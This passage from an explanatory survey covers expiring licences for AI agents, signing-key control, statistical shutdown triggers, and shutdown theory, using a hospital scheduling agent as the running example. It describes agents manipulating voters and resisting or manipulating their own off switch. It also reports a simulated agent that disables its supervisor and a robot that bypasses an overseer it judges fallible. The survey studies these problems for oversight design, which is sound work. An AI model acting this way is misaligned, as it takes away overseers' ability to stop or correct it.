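The 12-hour licence works best here. Shorter licences stop a bad agent sooner, but their false stops lose far more time than that saves. The 24-hour licence does better if the managers are out of practice and each false stop leaves 60 hours uncovered, losing 8.7 hours a year compared with 9.8 for the 12-hour one. Real outages are probably less predictable than this assumes, since a cyberattack can take a hospital's servers down for weeks, and no sensible licence length would cover that.

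The daily estimate takes 12 hours on average to reveal a collapse in benefit, and run-on adds to that delay. With overlapping renewals, the last one before the bad estimate still has 18 hours left, so the agent keeps running for an average of 30 hours after the collapse, and 42 at worst.

The hospital can avoid most of this delay by adding a direct stop order that tells the database to refuse the agent's changes at once. The licence would then matter only if the order failed to get through. The hospital could also reduce the agent's permissions in stages. After six hours without a renewal, for example, the agent might still be able to fill gaps caused by sickness but no longer be able to rewrite next month's schedule.

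### Who holds the signing key

An expiring licence gives control to whoever can sign the next one. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes licences that name a model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. It describes the holder of the signing key as the governance authority, which could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who have to sign together.

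If the key is lost, every system that depends on it stops once its current licence runs out. With Petrie's chips the loss could be permanent, because the matching public key is part of the wiring. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places. If the key is stolen, the thief can issue unlimited valid licences and keep systems running. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

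Splitting the key guards against both loss and theft. If any three of five people can sign a licence together, the group can still sign after losing two shares, and a thief with two shares cannot sign one. Requiring more signatures would guard better against theft but worse against loss, the same trade-off as with voting sensors. But a licence renewed every six hours must be signed 1,460 times a year, and people who have to sign that often will soon automate it. The shares then sit on five networked computers, perhaps all maintained by the same technician.

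A government or an intruder could also seize the key and cut off some users while sparing others. Ansari considers this the main objection to disabling chips remotely, because many countries would refuse to give a foreign authority that much power over them. Ansari rates multi-party approval of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens if one signatory does not respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use the off switch to shut down other AI systems.

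Chandra and colleagues would let the people an agent affects decide whether to renew its licence. Each person has a limited stock of credits to spend for or against the agent. The scheme adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so broad support counts for more than a few large contributions. Five supporters who spend 4 credits each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 scores 36. Starting an agent takes a larger margin than keeping it running, and no amount of support can raise its computing budget above a separately certified safety limit.

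Chandra and colleagues present a mathematical model and identify the agent's manipulation of voters as the main unsolved problem. For example, a scheduling agent could win votes by giving the most active voters the shifts they like. They also think a halt should begin a review with due process rather than act as an instant kill switch, partly because an instant switch would itself attract manipulation.

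### Renewals that prove only that the agent is running

If the hospital's renewal service signs a licence whenever the agent asks for one, it repeats the mistake of letting a clock reset the watchdog. The request shows only that the agent is running and the network works, and an agent that is filling the schedule with errors can still send it on time.

Better hardware does not fix this. Chandra and colleagues point out that a chip can prove which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it stayed within a restricted environment, but not whether the result was harmful. Someone has to judge the harm separately, through an audit or a court-like process, and Chandra and colleagues suggest letting people challenge and appeal the finding.

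The hospital could at least make sure that each renewal uses new evidence. One way, based on Petrie's random numbers, is for the renewal service to send a new number to the program that estimates hours saved, and accept only a signed estimate that includes it. Nobody could then resubmit last month's estimate. However, the program could still attach the new number to a calculation based on last month's data, so the service should also check the dates of the shifts behind the estimate. Whether the estimate is good enough to justify a renewal is a statistical question.

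### Copies outside the scheme

A licence controls only the hardware or service that checks it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that once a developer distributes a model, a fully working copy can leave the secure hardware. The paper proposes a second layer of protection, in which models do not work properly without a key. Existing chips have no security blocks and will stay in use for years after chipmakers add them to new ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became unworkable, and gives the example of a powerful model released for anyone to download.

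The hospital is better placed than a chip regulator because its licence covers access to the schedule. A copy of the agent on a computer elsewhere could not change shifts without valid database credentials, but it could still email nurses to tell them their shifts had moved.

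## Statistical tests of whether a system is still doing good

Even an honest and up-to-date estimate of benefit varies from day to day. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent saves 10 staff hours a day on average, but sickness and other chance events give the daily figures a standard deviation of 20 hours. On about three days in ten, the agent will seem to waste staff time. The hospital therefore has to average over a longer period and decide what to do when the average is inconclusive.

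### Who bears the burden of proof

If the days are independent, averaging over n of them divides the standard deviation by √n. The standard deviation is then 7.6 hours for a weekly mean and 3.8 hours for a four-week mean. A lenient rule that stops the agent only if the mean is below zero will wrongly stop the good agent in about 9% of weekly reviews and 0.4% of four-week reviews.

A strict rule stops the agent unless the data show a benefit. At the usual one-sided 5% level, the mean time saved must reach a threshold that a useless agent would reach in only 5% of reviews, whereas the lenient rule lets a useless agent continue in half of them. However, the strict rule also stops the good agent more often when there is less data. With one week of data, the threshold is 12.4 hours a day, which is more than the good agent really saves, so the rule stops it in 63% of weeks. With four weeks of data,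 the threshold falls to 6.2 hours a day, and the rule stops the good agent in 16% of reviews.

Longer review periods allow more harm. Suppose the agent turns bad on the first day of a period and starts losing the hospital 10 hours a day. For the last column of the table, we assume, as in earlier examples, that the agent turns bad once in five years and that each false stop loses the hospital 20 hours.

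| Rule | Review | Good agent wrongly stopped | False stops per year | Hours lost before a bad agent stops | Total hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Weekly | 9% | 4.8 | 77 | 112 |
| Lenient | Every four weeks | 0.4% | 0.05 | 281 | 57 |
| Strict | Weekly | 63% | 33 | 70 | 665 |
| Strict | Every four weeks | 16% | 2.1 | 280 | 97 |

The strict rule mainly helps against an agent that does nothing useful, because the lenient rule catches an agent that does obvious damage almost as quickly as the strict one does. The hospital would need 44 days of data to keep the chances of wrongly stopping the good agent and wrongly renewing a useless one at 5% each. If the good agent saved only 5 hours a day, the hospital would need almost six months of data.

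The hospital could change the burden of proof over time. Before launch, managers still make the real schedule, so refusing permission does little harm and the vendor should have to prove a benefit. Once the wards depend on the agent, every false stop does damage, so a more lenient rule makes sense.

All these figures assume that each day's result is independent of the others. If results on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a wave of flu lasts for several days, the lenient four-week rule stops the good agent in about 6% of reviews instead of 0.4%.

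### Looking too often

Each review gives an unlucky run of days another chance to trigger a shutdown. The lenient weekly rule is 99% likely to stop a good agent at least once in a year. Under the strict rule, repeated reviews can also let a useless agent pass. If a vendor can resubmit a useless agent every week until it passes at the 5% level, the agent has a 93% chance of passing within a year.

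Clinical trials face the same problem when researchers look at the results before the end. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end gives an 8.3% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, four looks raised this to more than 11%. The total risk is less than the sum of the risks at each look because later looks reuse earlier data, but with unlimited looks a false finding eventually becomes certain.

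*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated trial of two treatments that each work 30% of the time. After 143 patients per group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good treatments, was 0.042, which would normally count as significant. At the end of the trial the difference was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.21.

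Trials guard against this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. For a trial with five evenly spaced looks, Ciolino and colleagues compare three common sets of boundaries:

- Pocock boundaries require a p-value below about 0.016 at every look.
- Haybittle–Peto boundaries require 0.001 at the first four looks and the ordinary 0.05 at the last.
- O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are extremely strict at first and loosen to about 0.04 at the end.

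O'Brien–Fleming boundaries suit the volatility of early results and add little to the sample size. In the A/B testing simulations, adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519. A more flexible version lets researchers divide the 5% false-positive rate across the trial without fixing the exact dates of the looks in advance. A Brazilian trial of surgery to remove clots after a stroke used this method. It stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, because the p-value of 0.004 was below the limit of 0.0125 for that stage.

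Trials can also stop for futility, when a useful result has become unlikely. Researchers often calculate conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far, and consider stopping if it falls below 10% or 20%. A trial of intensive glucose control after stroke stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. About 20.5% of the intensively treated patients had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% of the other patients.

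A benefit condition is a kind of futility rule, but a scheduling agent has no planned end date, so there is no final result to predict. The hospital would have to set a fixed evaluation point, such as an annual review, or use a test that can run indefinitely.

### Tests without a planned end

Abraham Wald developed a test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, which factories used to check production quality during the Second World War. After each observation, it compares how well two hypotheses explain all the data so far. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the agent saves or loses 10 hours a day, and accepts a 1% chance of error either way. If the standard deviation is 20 hours, the hospital only needs to keep a running total of hours saved, declaring the agent good if the total reaches +92 and bad if it reaches −92. This takes about ten days on average, whereas a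 test of fixed length would need 22 days for the same error rates.

The test takes longer if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. With an agent that saves nothing, the hospital would wait about 27 days on average, and the wait has no upper limit. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be why Wald's test never became common in clinical trials.

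Old successes also have to stop counting toward the running total. Otherwise, after 100 good days the total would be about 1,000 hours, and an agent that then turned bad could run for more than 100 days before the total fell back to zero. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart prevents this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes positive. If the hospital stops the agent when the total reaches −100, it will falsely stop the good agent about once in two and a half years and will stop the bad one after about ten days. The total loss is about 28 hours a year, half that of the best rule in the table.

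More recent methods, called anytime-valid, let people check the data as often as they like and stop for any reason. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "the agent saves no time", at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. If the gambler reaches £20, the hospital can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, however often it has checked the data.

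In the hospital example, one good way to bet multiplies the stake by about 1.13 after a day when the agent saves 10 hours, by 3.1 after a day when it saves 50, and by 0.4 after a day when it loses 30. The good agent would take about 26 days on average to show that it is doing good. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this method is Wald's test without the lower boundary. The hospital could also bet against the hypothesis that the agent is doing good, and stop the agent if that bet succeeds. The 5% limit on false stops would then apply to the agent's whole working life instead of to each review.

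That guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the data are true. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an anytime-valid monitor to watch programs that forecast things like electricity use, traffic and weather. The monitor assumed exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. On exchangeable artificial data, it gave a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On uncontaminated real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, while the guarantee allows about seven. Real data may contain real changes, so some of those alarms might have been justified. But the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data that contained no change, when it was connected to a program that kept adjusting itself.

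The automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. Each alarm made the forecasting program adapt more aggressively, and during one disturbance in the weather data this multiplied one model's error by twelve. A simpler part of the system, which limited the influence of extreme observations but offered no statistical guarantee, worked much better against isolated errors. Han and Qu recommend first testing any such monitor on data known to contain no change. The hospital could do this with records from before it had an agent, which would at least show how often weekends and winters set off the trigger.

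A monitor can sometimes be designed to ignore outside changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes one for models that predict which borrowers will default. It takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only whether the model still separates riskier loans from safer ones, so a recession that raises every borrower's risk alike should not trigger it. The hospital could compare wards within the same week, which would remove the effect of a flu season that hits all of them equally.

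### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Better statistics can't help if the trigger measures the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were about four times as likely to die as those without them. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively. US regulators had approved the drugs for serious rhythm disorders, and many doctors also prescribed them after heart attacks, expecting to save lives.

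The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) describes how the researchers first gave every patient one or more of the drugs, and kept only the patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the main trial had therefore already shown a large measured benefit.

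By April 1989, 33 patients taking encainide or flecainide in a placebo-controlled trial had died suddenly, compared with nine on placebo. Deaths from all causes totaled 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs when only 15% of the expected sudden deaths had been recorded. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died or been resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

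The researchers had planned a one-sided test for benefit only. Before any results came in, the board added a boundary for harm, which the data later crossed. Without that boundary, the board could still have stopped the trial but would have had no agreed standard for doing so.

In September 1988 the board had seen reports of 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The groups were labelled only as drugs X and Y, and the board chose not to find out which was which because there were so few deaths. The reported figures would already have crossed the boundary for harm. But some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the complete figures for that date, 10 and 22, would not have crossed it.

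Nobody could tell whether deaths during the selection period at the start of the trial were unusual, because everyone took a drug in those weeks. When the researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, they added a placebo group to this period. In the first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and three on placebo died suddenly, and the board ended that trial too.

### Goodhart's law

Extra heartbeats predicted death while doctors only observed them, but stopped predicting it reliably once doctors used drugs to suppress them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

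Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Suppose the hospital tries ten versions of its agent for a week each and keeps the one with the highest estimated saving. If all ten really save 10 hours a day, the winner will still appear to save about 22, because choosing the highest score also chooses the luckiest week. The hospital can correct this by testing the winner again on new data. A retest won't correct the error in the heart trial, where the measurements were accurate and the link between the measure and survival had broken. (An agent that deliberately inflates its score adds a further problem.)

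Hours saved might fail as a measure in the same way as extra heartbeats. When managers scheduled by hand, saving time may have been a sign of a well-run ward. An agent chosen for saving time could save it by skipping the phone calls in which managers used to find out who was exhausted.

### What would have happened without the agent

Comparison with a placebo group revealed the harm in the heart trial, but most deployed AI systems have no control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can pass its developer's tests even if no one has measured its effect on people.

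Comparing results before and after the system's introduction is easy but can mislead. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025) shows how outcomes that were already improving can keep improving after a system arrives, even if they would have improved faster without it. Another approach is to estimate how long people would have taken to do the same work. Epoch AI did this for software engineers and treats its result as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. If the hospital's agent makes 300 small shift swaps a week, the estimate shouldn't include the time managers would have needed for all 300, because they would never have made most of them.

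A randomised comparison avoids these problems, but people may refuse to take part once they depend on the system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers even these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to join at all. (Lower pay than in the first study probably contributed.)

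METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its data showed. A strict benefit condition would have required withdrawing the tools anyway, because neither group had a proven gain, while a lenient one would have allowed keeping them. It can become harder to prove that a tool works as people value it more.

Each week, managers schedule one ward by hand to stay in practice. If the hospital chose that ward at random, it could also serve as a comparison. Each week's result would be noisy, since comparing one ward with nineteen others is hardly more precise than measuring the one ward alone, but combining the results over a year would give a clearer estimate.

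Deployed AI can be tested in randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two programs that write notes from recorded consultations, or to neither. Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and Microsoft's DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. A shutdown rule based strictly on time saved would have kept Nabla and stopped DAX, even though the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely and doctors reported similar performance from both, as well as signs of less burnout. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, a larger but non-randomised study, compared more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians and also found modest savings.

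Doctors in the randomised trial said that both programs occasionally made clinically significant mistakes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a trial can prove that a program saves time without showing that the notes keep their clinical meaning or that later care is safe.

### Rare and late harms

Suppose the scheduling agent saves 10 staff hours a day but, on average once every 200 days, leaves a ward so short of staff that a patient comes to serious harm. If the hospital counts that harm as equal to 3,000 staff hours, the harm averages 15 hours a day, and the agent does more harm than good. Yet 87% of four-week reviews would include no such event and would show only the 10 hours a day saved.

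The verdict also depends on the figure of 3,000 hours. The agent passes at any figure below 2,000. Ward managers, patients and the finance department may reasonably disagree about this number, and data cannot settle the disagreement. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes keeping several indicators separate for each group of people affected, instead of adding them into one score. The hospital could then set a minimum for each. This avoids some arguments about weights, but each indicator adds another chance of a false trip. With five independent indicators that each wrongly fail 5% of the time, a good agent would fail at least one in 23% of reviews.

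Other harms are common enough to measure but come to light late. A bank may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated delays of 30 to 180 days with about 590,000 transactions, and tested whether substitute measures could reveal problems in the meantime. The measures detected every change in the kinds of transaction coming in. They missed changes in which the transactions looked the same but different ones were fraudulent, which no method could have caught without knowing the outcomes.

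*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) explains that if a medical program warns that a patient is at risk and doctors prevent the emergency, nobody learns whether the warning was right. Leaving some patients untreated would show whether the warnings are accurate, but may be unethical. The same review describes a system that uses a language model to extract likely diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging program's predictions. This gives faster feedback, but the feedback includes the language model's own mistakes.

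A review found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites the review, proposes presuming that a tool's performance has not fallen by more than an acceptable amount until a test shows otherwise. A hospital with too little outcome data to detect a larger fall would therefore keep using the tool.

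### Missing data

Data are often missing for reasons related to the result. On a chaotic day, when the agent has performed badly, staff may be too busy to record their hours. If the two worst days of every week went unrecorded, a useless agent would appear to save more than 8 hours a day, almost as much as the good agent saves.

The hospital could count every missing day as a bad one, but then an ordinary computer fault might end the licence. Ignoring missing days could let the licence continue when it should end. The hospital could instead allow, say, two missing days in four weeks, count any others as bad, and have someone reconstruct a few of the missing days from payroll records. Payroll data arrive later but do not depend on how busy the ward was. The hospital should set these rules in advance, because anyone who already knows the result can find a plausible reason to leave out an inconvenient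 day.

### Who designs the measure

Clinical trials often give such decisions to an independent monitoring board, as the heart trial did. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says that the sponsor, the company or institute running the trial, sets up the board but the board should be independent of it. During the trial, board members are often the only people who can see the results for each treatment, and they are supposed to weigh safety and benefit together. The sponsor decides whether to follow the board's recommendations, though the University of Washington slides say sponsors almost always do.

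Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat statistical boundaries as guidelines and not to consider them in isolation. An automatic trigger can't use that judgement, so the hospital might let the trigger restrict the agent but leave a board to decide whether to end its licence.

Who designs the test also matters. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) analyses a mathematical model in which a manager wants head office to adopt a new product and can falsify the test results, at some cost. Head office does better if someone else designs the test, even someone who wants the product adopted just as much. A manager who designs the test prefers a lenient one, because it leaves fewer bad results to falsify. A separate designer doesn't bear the cost of falsifying results and so has less reason to make the test lenient.

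Surprisingly, the model also shows that perfect audits can lead to a weaker test than imperfect ones. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that a new version of its agent is an improvement, and would adopt it if that chance rose to 50%. If the vendor both designs and runs the test, and the hospital's audits catch all falsification, the vendor's best choice is an honest but weak test that passes every good version and 43% of the bad ones. A pass then raises the chance to exactly 50%, just enough for the hospital to adopt the new version. With imperfect audits, the hospital would distrust a pass from such a weak test, so the vendor would have to offer a stricter one.

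This is theory, and it assumes that the vendor can choose any test at no cost. The practical remedy is to take that choice away from the vendor. In the model, perfect audits are best if an unbiased person designs the test. The hospital could have its own statistician choose the measure, the review period and which wards to schedule by hand, and let the vendor comment on the plan before any data arrive.

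## Theory of agents that can influence their own shutdown

An independent statistician can stop a vendor from choosing an easy test, but the scheduling agent may still influence its own results. Theorists study this problem with simple models in which an agent ranks possible outcomes and picks the action with the best expected result. Saying that such an agent "prefers" to keep running means only that it would choose to. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of today's AI obviously corresponds to such a rule. The models therefore can't predict what a particular system will do, but they show which goals and beliefs would give an agent a reason to interfere with its trigger. Perez reviewed about 130 sources and found progress on preventing resistance to shutdown, but no robust solution.

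### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the basic argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that a robot needs no survival instinct to have a reason to stay on. If it has to be running to reach its goal, whatever that goal is, staying on is a step towards it. For example, a scheduling agent that values only staff hours saved, and expects to save 70 next week, stands to lose those 70 hours if its licence lapses.

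Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks people draw too much from this argument. An agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Staying on may serve one goal without serving all of them together, and a catastrophe would badly set back most goals. Anyone who predicts that an agent would resist shutdown even then has to say what its goals are and how much weight each has.

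Krakovna and Kramár tried to avoid that burden with a theorem, which Thorstad restates. Their agent is in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. If a set makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to produces another set that fits the training just as well. Under the new set, staying on is the best choice if the agent gives enough weight to the future. When there are many such states, most of the possible sets of rewards favour staying on.

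Thorstad objects that training constrains behavior in unfamiliar situations more than the argument assumes. An AI system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. This seems right about current AI, and it suggests including plenty of stop requests in training so that a real one is not unfamiliar.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

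In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the idea of a "corrigible" agent. Thorstad lists their four conditions for corrigibility. The agent must tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

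*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes utility indifference, a method that Soares and colleagues developed. The agent follows one set of values, suited to ordinary work, until someone presses the shutdown button, and then follows another that favours being off. A correction makes the agent expect to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. If the scheduling agent expects 70 hours of value from working and none from being off, the correction adds 70 hours to the value of being off. The agent then gains nothing by blocking the button or by provoking someone to press it.

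This assumes that designers can give an agent exactly the values they choose, and that the correction always matches what the agent expects. If the agent expects 70 hours, it gains 10 by blocking the button when the correction is 60, and 10 by getting someone to press it when the correction is 80. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that training could produce such a precise balance.

The main objection is that indifference does not make an agent cooperative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, the method makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to repair a broken button, so it fails one of the four conditions. It might also remove a working button for a trivial gain. For example, it might delete the program that enforces its licence because it needs the disk space.

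Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns, a problem studied by Orseau and Armstrong (2016). Suppose managers interrupt the scheduling agent whenever it edits the night shift. If it learns from whatever follows each action, it may come to avoid the night shift or the managers. Some learning methods, called off-policy, instead judge an action by what would follow if the agent then acted as well as possible, so a later interruption does not count against the action. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong proved that off-policy methods can learn the same best behaviour with interruptions as without them, provided the interruptions are suitably limited.

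That result is useful for training, but it doesn't show whether a trained agent that can model its off switch would leave the switch alone. It also applies to interruptions after which the agent continues learning, whereas an agent that permanently loses its licence stops learning.

Carey and Everitt (2023) set a stricter standard, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises. The agent must always shut down on request, and must ensure it receives the request whenever continuing to run would do more harm than good. Shutting down must also never be harmful. Changing the agent's values cannot guarantee that shutdown is harmless if, for example, ward managers have come to rely on the agent and forgotten how to write a schedule themselves.

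### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper show why these requirements conflict.

In Thorstad's restatement of the first theorem, an agent can make a press of the shutdown button less likely, make it more likely, or leave the button alone. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. This holds however weak the preference is. For example, an agent that expects to gain a single staff hour by running will cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10% if it can do so without giving anything up.

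Five of the six assumptions about the agent are familiar from theories of rational choice. Its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, doesn't mind which of two equally good outcomes it gets, and plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not whether it interfered with the button to get them.

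An agent could avoid the first theorem's conclusion by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the second theorem as showing that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. For example, a good scheduling agent must distinguish a week that saves 70 hours from one that saves 71. If it values shutdown exactly as much as the 70-hour week, it will resist shutdown when it expects to save 71 hours and seek it when it expects to save 69.

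The third theorem concerns patience. The abstract of another version of the paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, states that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent could save 10 staff hours a day for ever, and being off is worth nothing to it. If it values each day at 90% of the day before, its whole future is worth 100 hours; at 99%, it is worth 1,000. To cut the risk of permanent shutdown by ten percentage points, the first agent would waste up to 10 staff hours and the second up to 100. Developers can't simply train agents to be less patient, because patience also makes them good at long projects.

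Thorstad's main objection is that the first theorem leaves out what an agent learns from being asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting, yet drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop because the request is evidence that running may do harm. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had defied them, which breaks the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that special training is needed only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore urgent warnings.

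The objection is strongest when a person asks the agent to stop and explains why. When a licence lapses because a server has failed, the lapse gives the agent no evidence of harm and doesn't reflect anyone's wishes, so Thornley's reasoning applies more strongly.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would prefer a day that saves 12 hours to one that saves 8, but would have no preference between running for a day and running for a year. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. The agents could make the game longer by pressing a button. They learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

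Thorstad thinks that being neutral about how long it runs makes an agent sacrifice too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 101, an ordinary agent always takes the long game, while a neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 51. The loss is real, but it arises only when the agent can choose how long it runs, and the hospital would rather make that choice itself. A more worrying case is an agent that doesn't prevent an ordinary crash because it has no preference for still running afterwards.

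### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues make obedience outrank everything else, rather than removing the agent's preference about shutdown. They begin with an agent whose utility is the value of its task plus a bonus for obeying. The agent must earn the bonus by stopping when told to stop and by running when told to run, and the bonus must be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying.

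No fixed bonus for obedience is large enough if tasks can pile up. If obedience is worth 100 hours and each task saves 30, the agent will obey when three tasks are waiting but not when four are. With an infinite bonus, the agent could not tell a good schedule from a bad one, because infinity plus 50 hours is no more than infinity plus 5. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first checks whether each option obeys the instruction, and compares the tasks only if there is a tie. They prove that this ranking meets all their conditions, however many tasks are waiting.

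*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives another example of a finite reward failing. In its model, a supervisor (the "mother") interrupts a learning agent (the "child"). The agent earns one reward for serving her requests and another for its own activity, and it can permanently switch her off. With the model's training settings, it switches her off if the reward for serving her is less than about 82% of its own reward. In versions where the supervisor could stop the agent and its own reward was high, it frequently switched her off in all five runs of each version. In versions where she corrected it instead, the probability that it switched her off was close to zero. To prevent the agent from switching her off, the reward for serving her would have to grow along with the agent's own reward.

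Absolute priority is easy to write down but hard to train. Developers often teach an AI system what people want by showing it pairs of options and which one a person chose. Benavoli and colleagues note that if these examples don't record whether the person had asked the agent to stop, the agent will learn whichever choice was more common. If people usually wanted it running, it will learn that running is better, even when someone tells it to stop. They suggest building in the priority and having the agent learn only the value of the tasks, but leave open how.

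Strict rules also cause difficulty under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a strict rule against killing would forbid driving, because every journey carries some risk of death. Similarly, a strict rule to maximise the chance of obeying a stop command could lead the scheduling agent to spend all day checking its connection to the licence server, because even a tiny increase in that chance would outrank any amount of useful work. Benavoli and colleagues think the stop command is easier to handle than most moral rules because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for example by keeping a qualified pilot on hand for when an autopilot switches off.

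Their proof also assumes that the agent can't influence whether the instruction is given. An agent that always obeys a stop command might still act earlier to keep anyone from issuing one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the agent a reason to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

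Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

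If a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being good, deferring to the overseer is better than acting only if the overseer's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If the robot's probability that the action is good is p, and p is above one half, e must be below 1 − p. The overseer therefore has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. For example, a robot that is 99% sure an action is good will bypass an overseer who errs 2% of the time.

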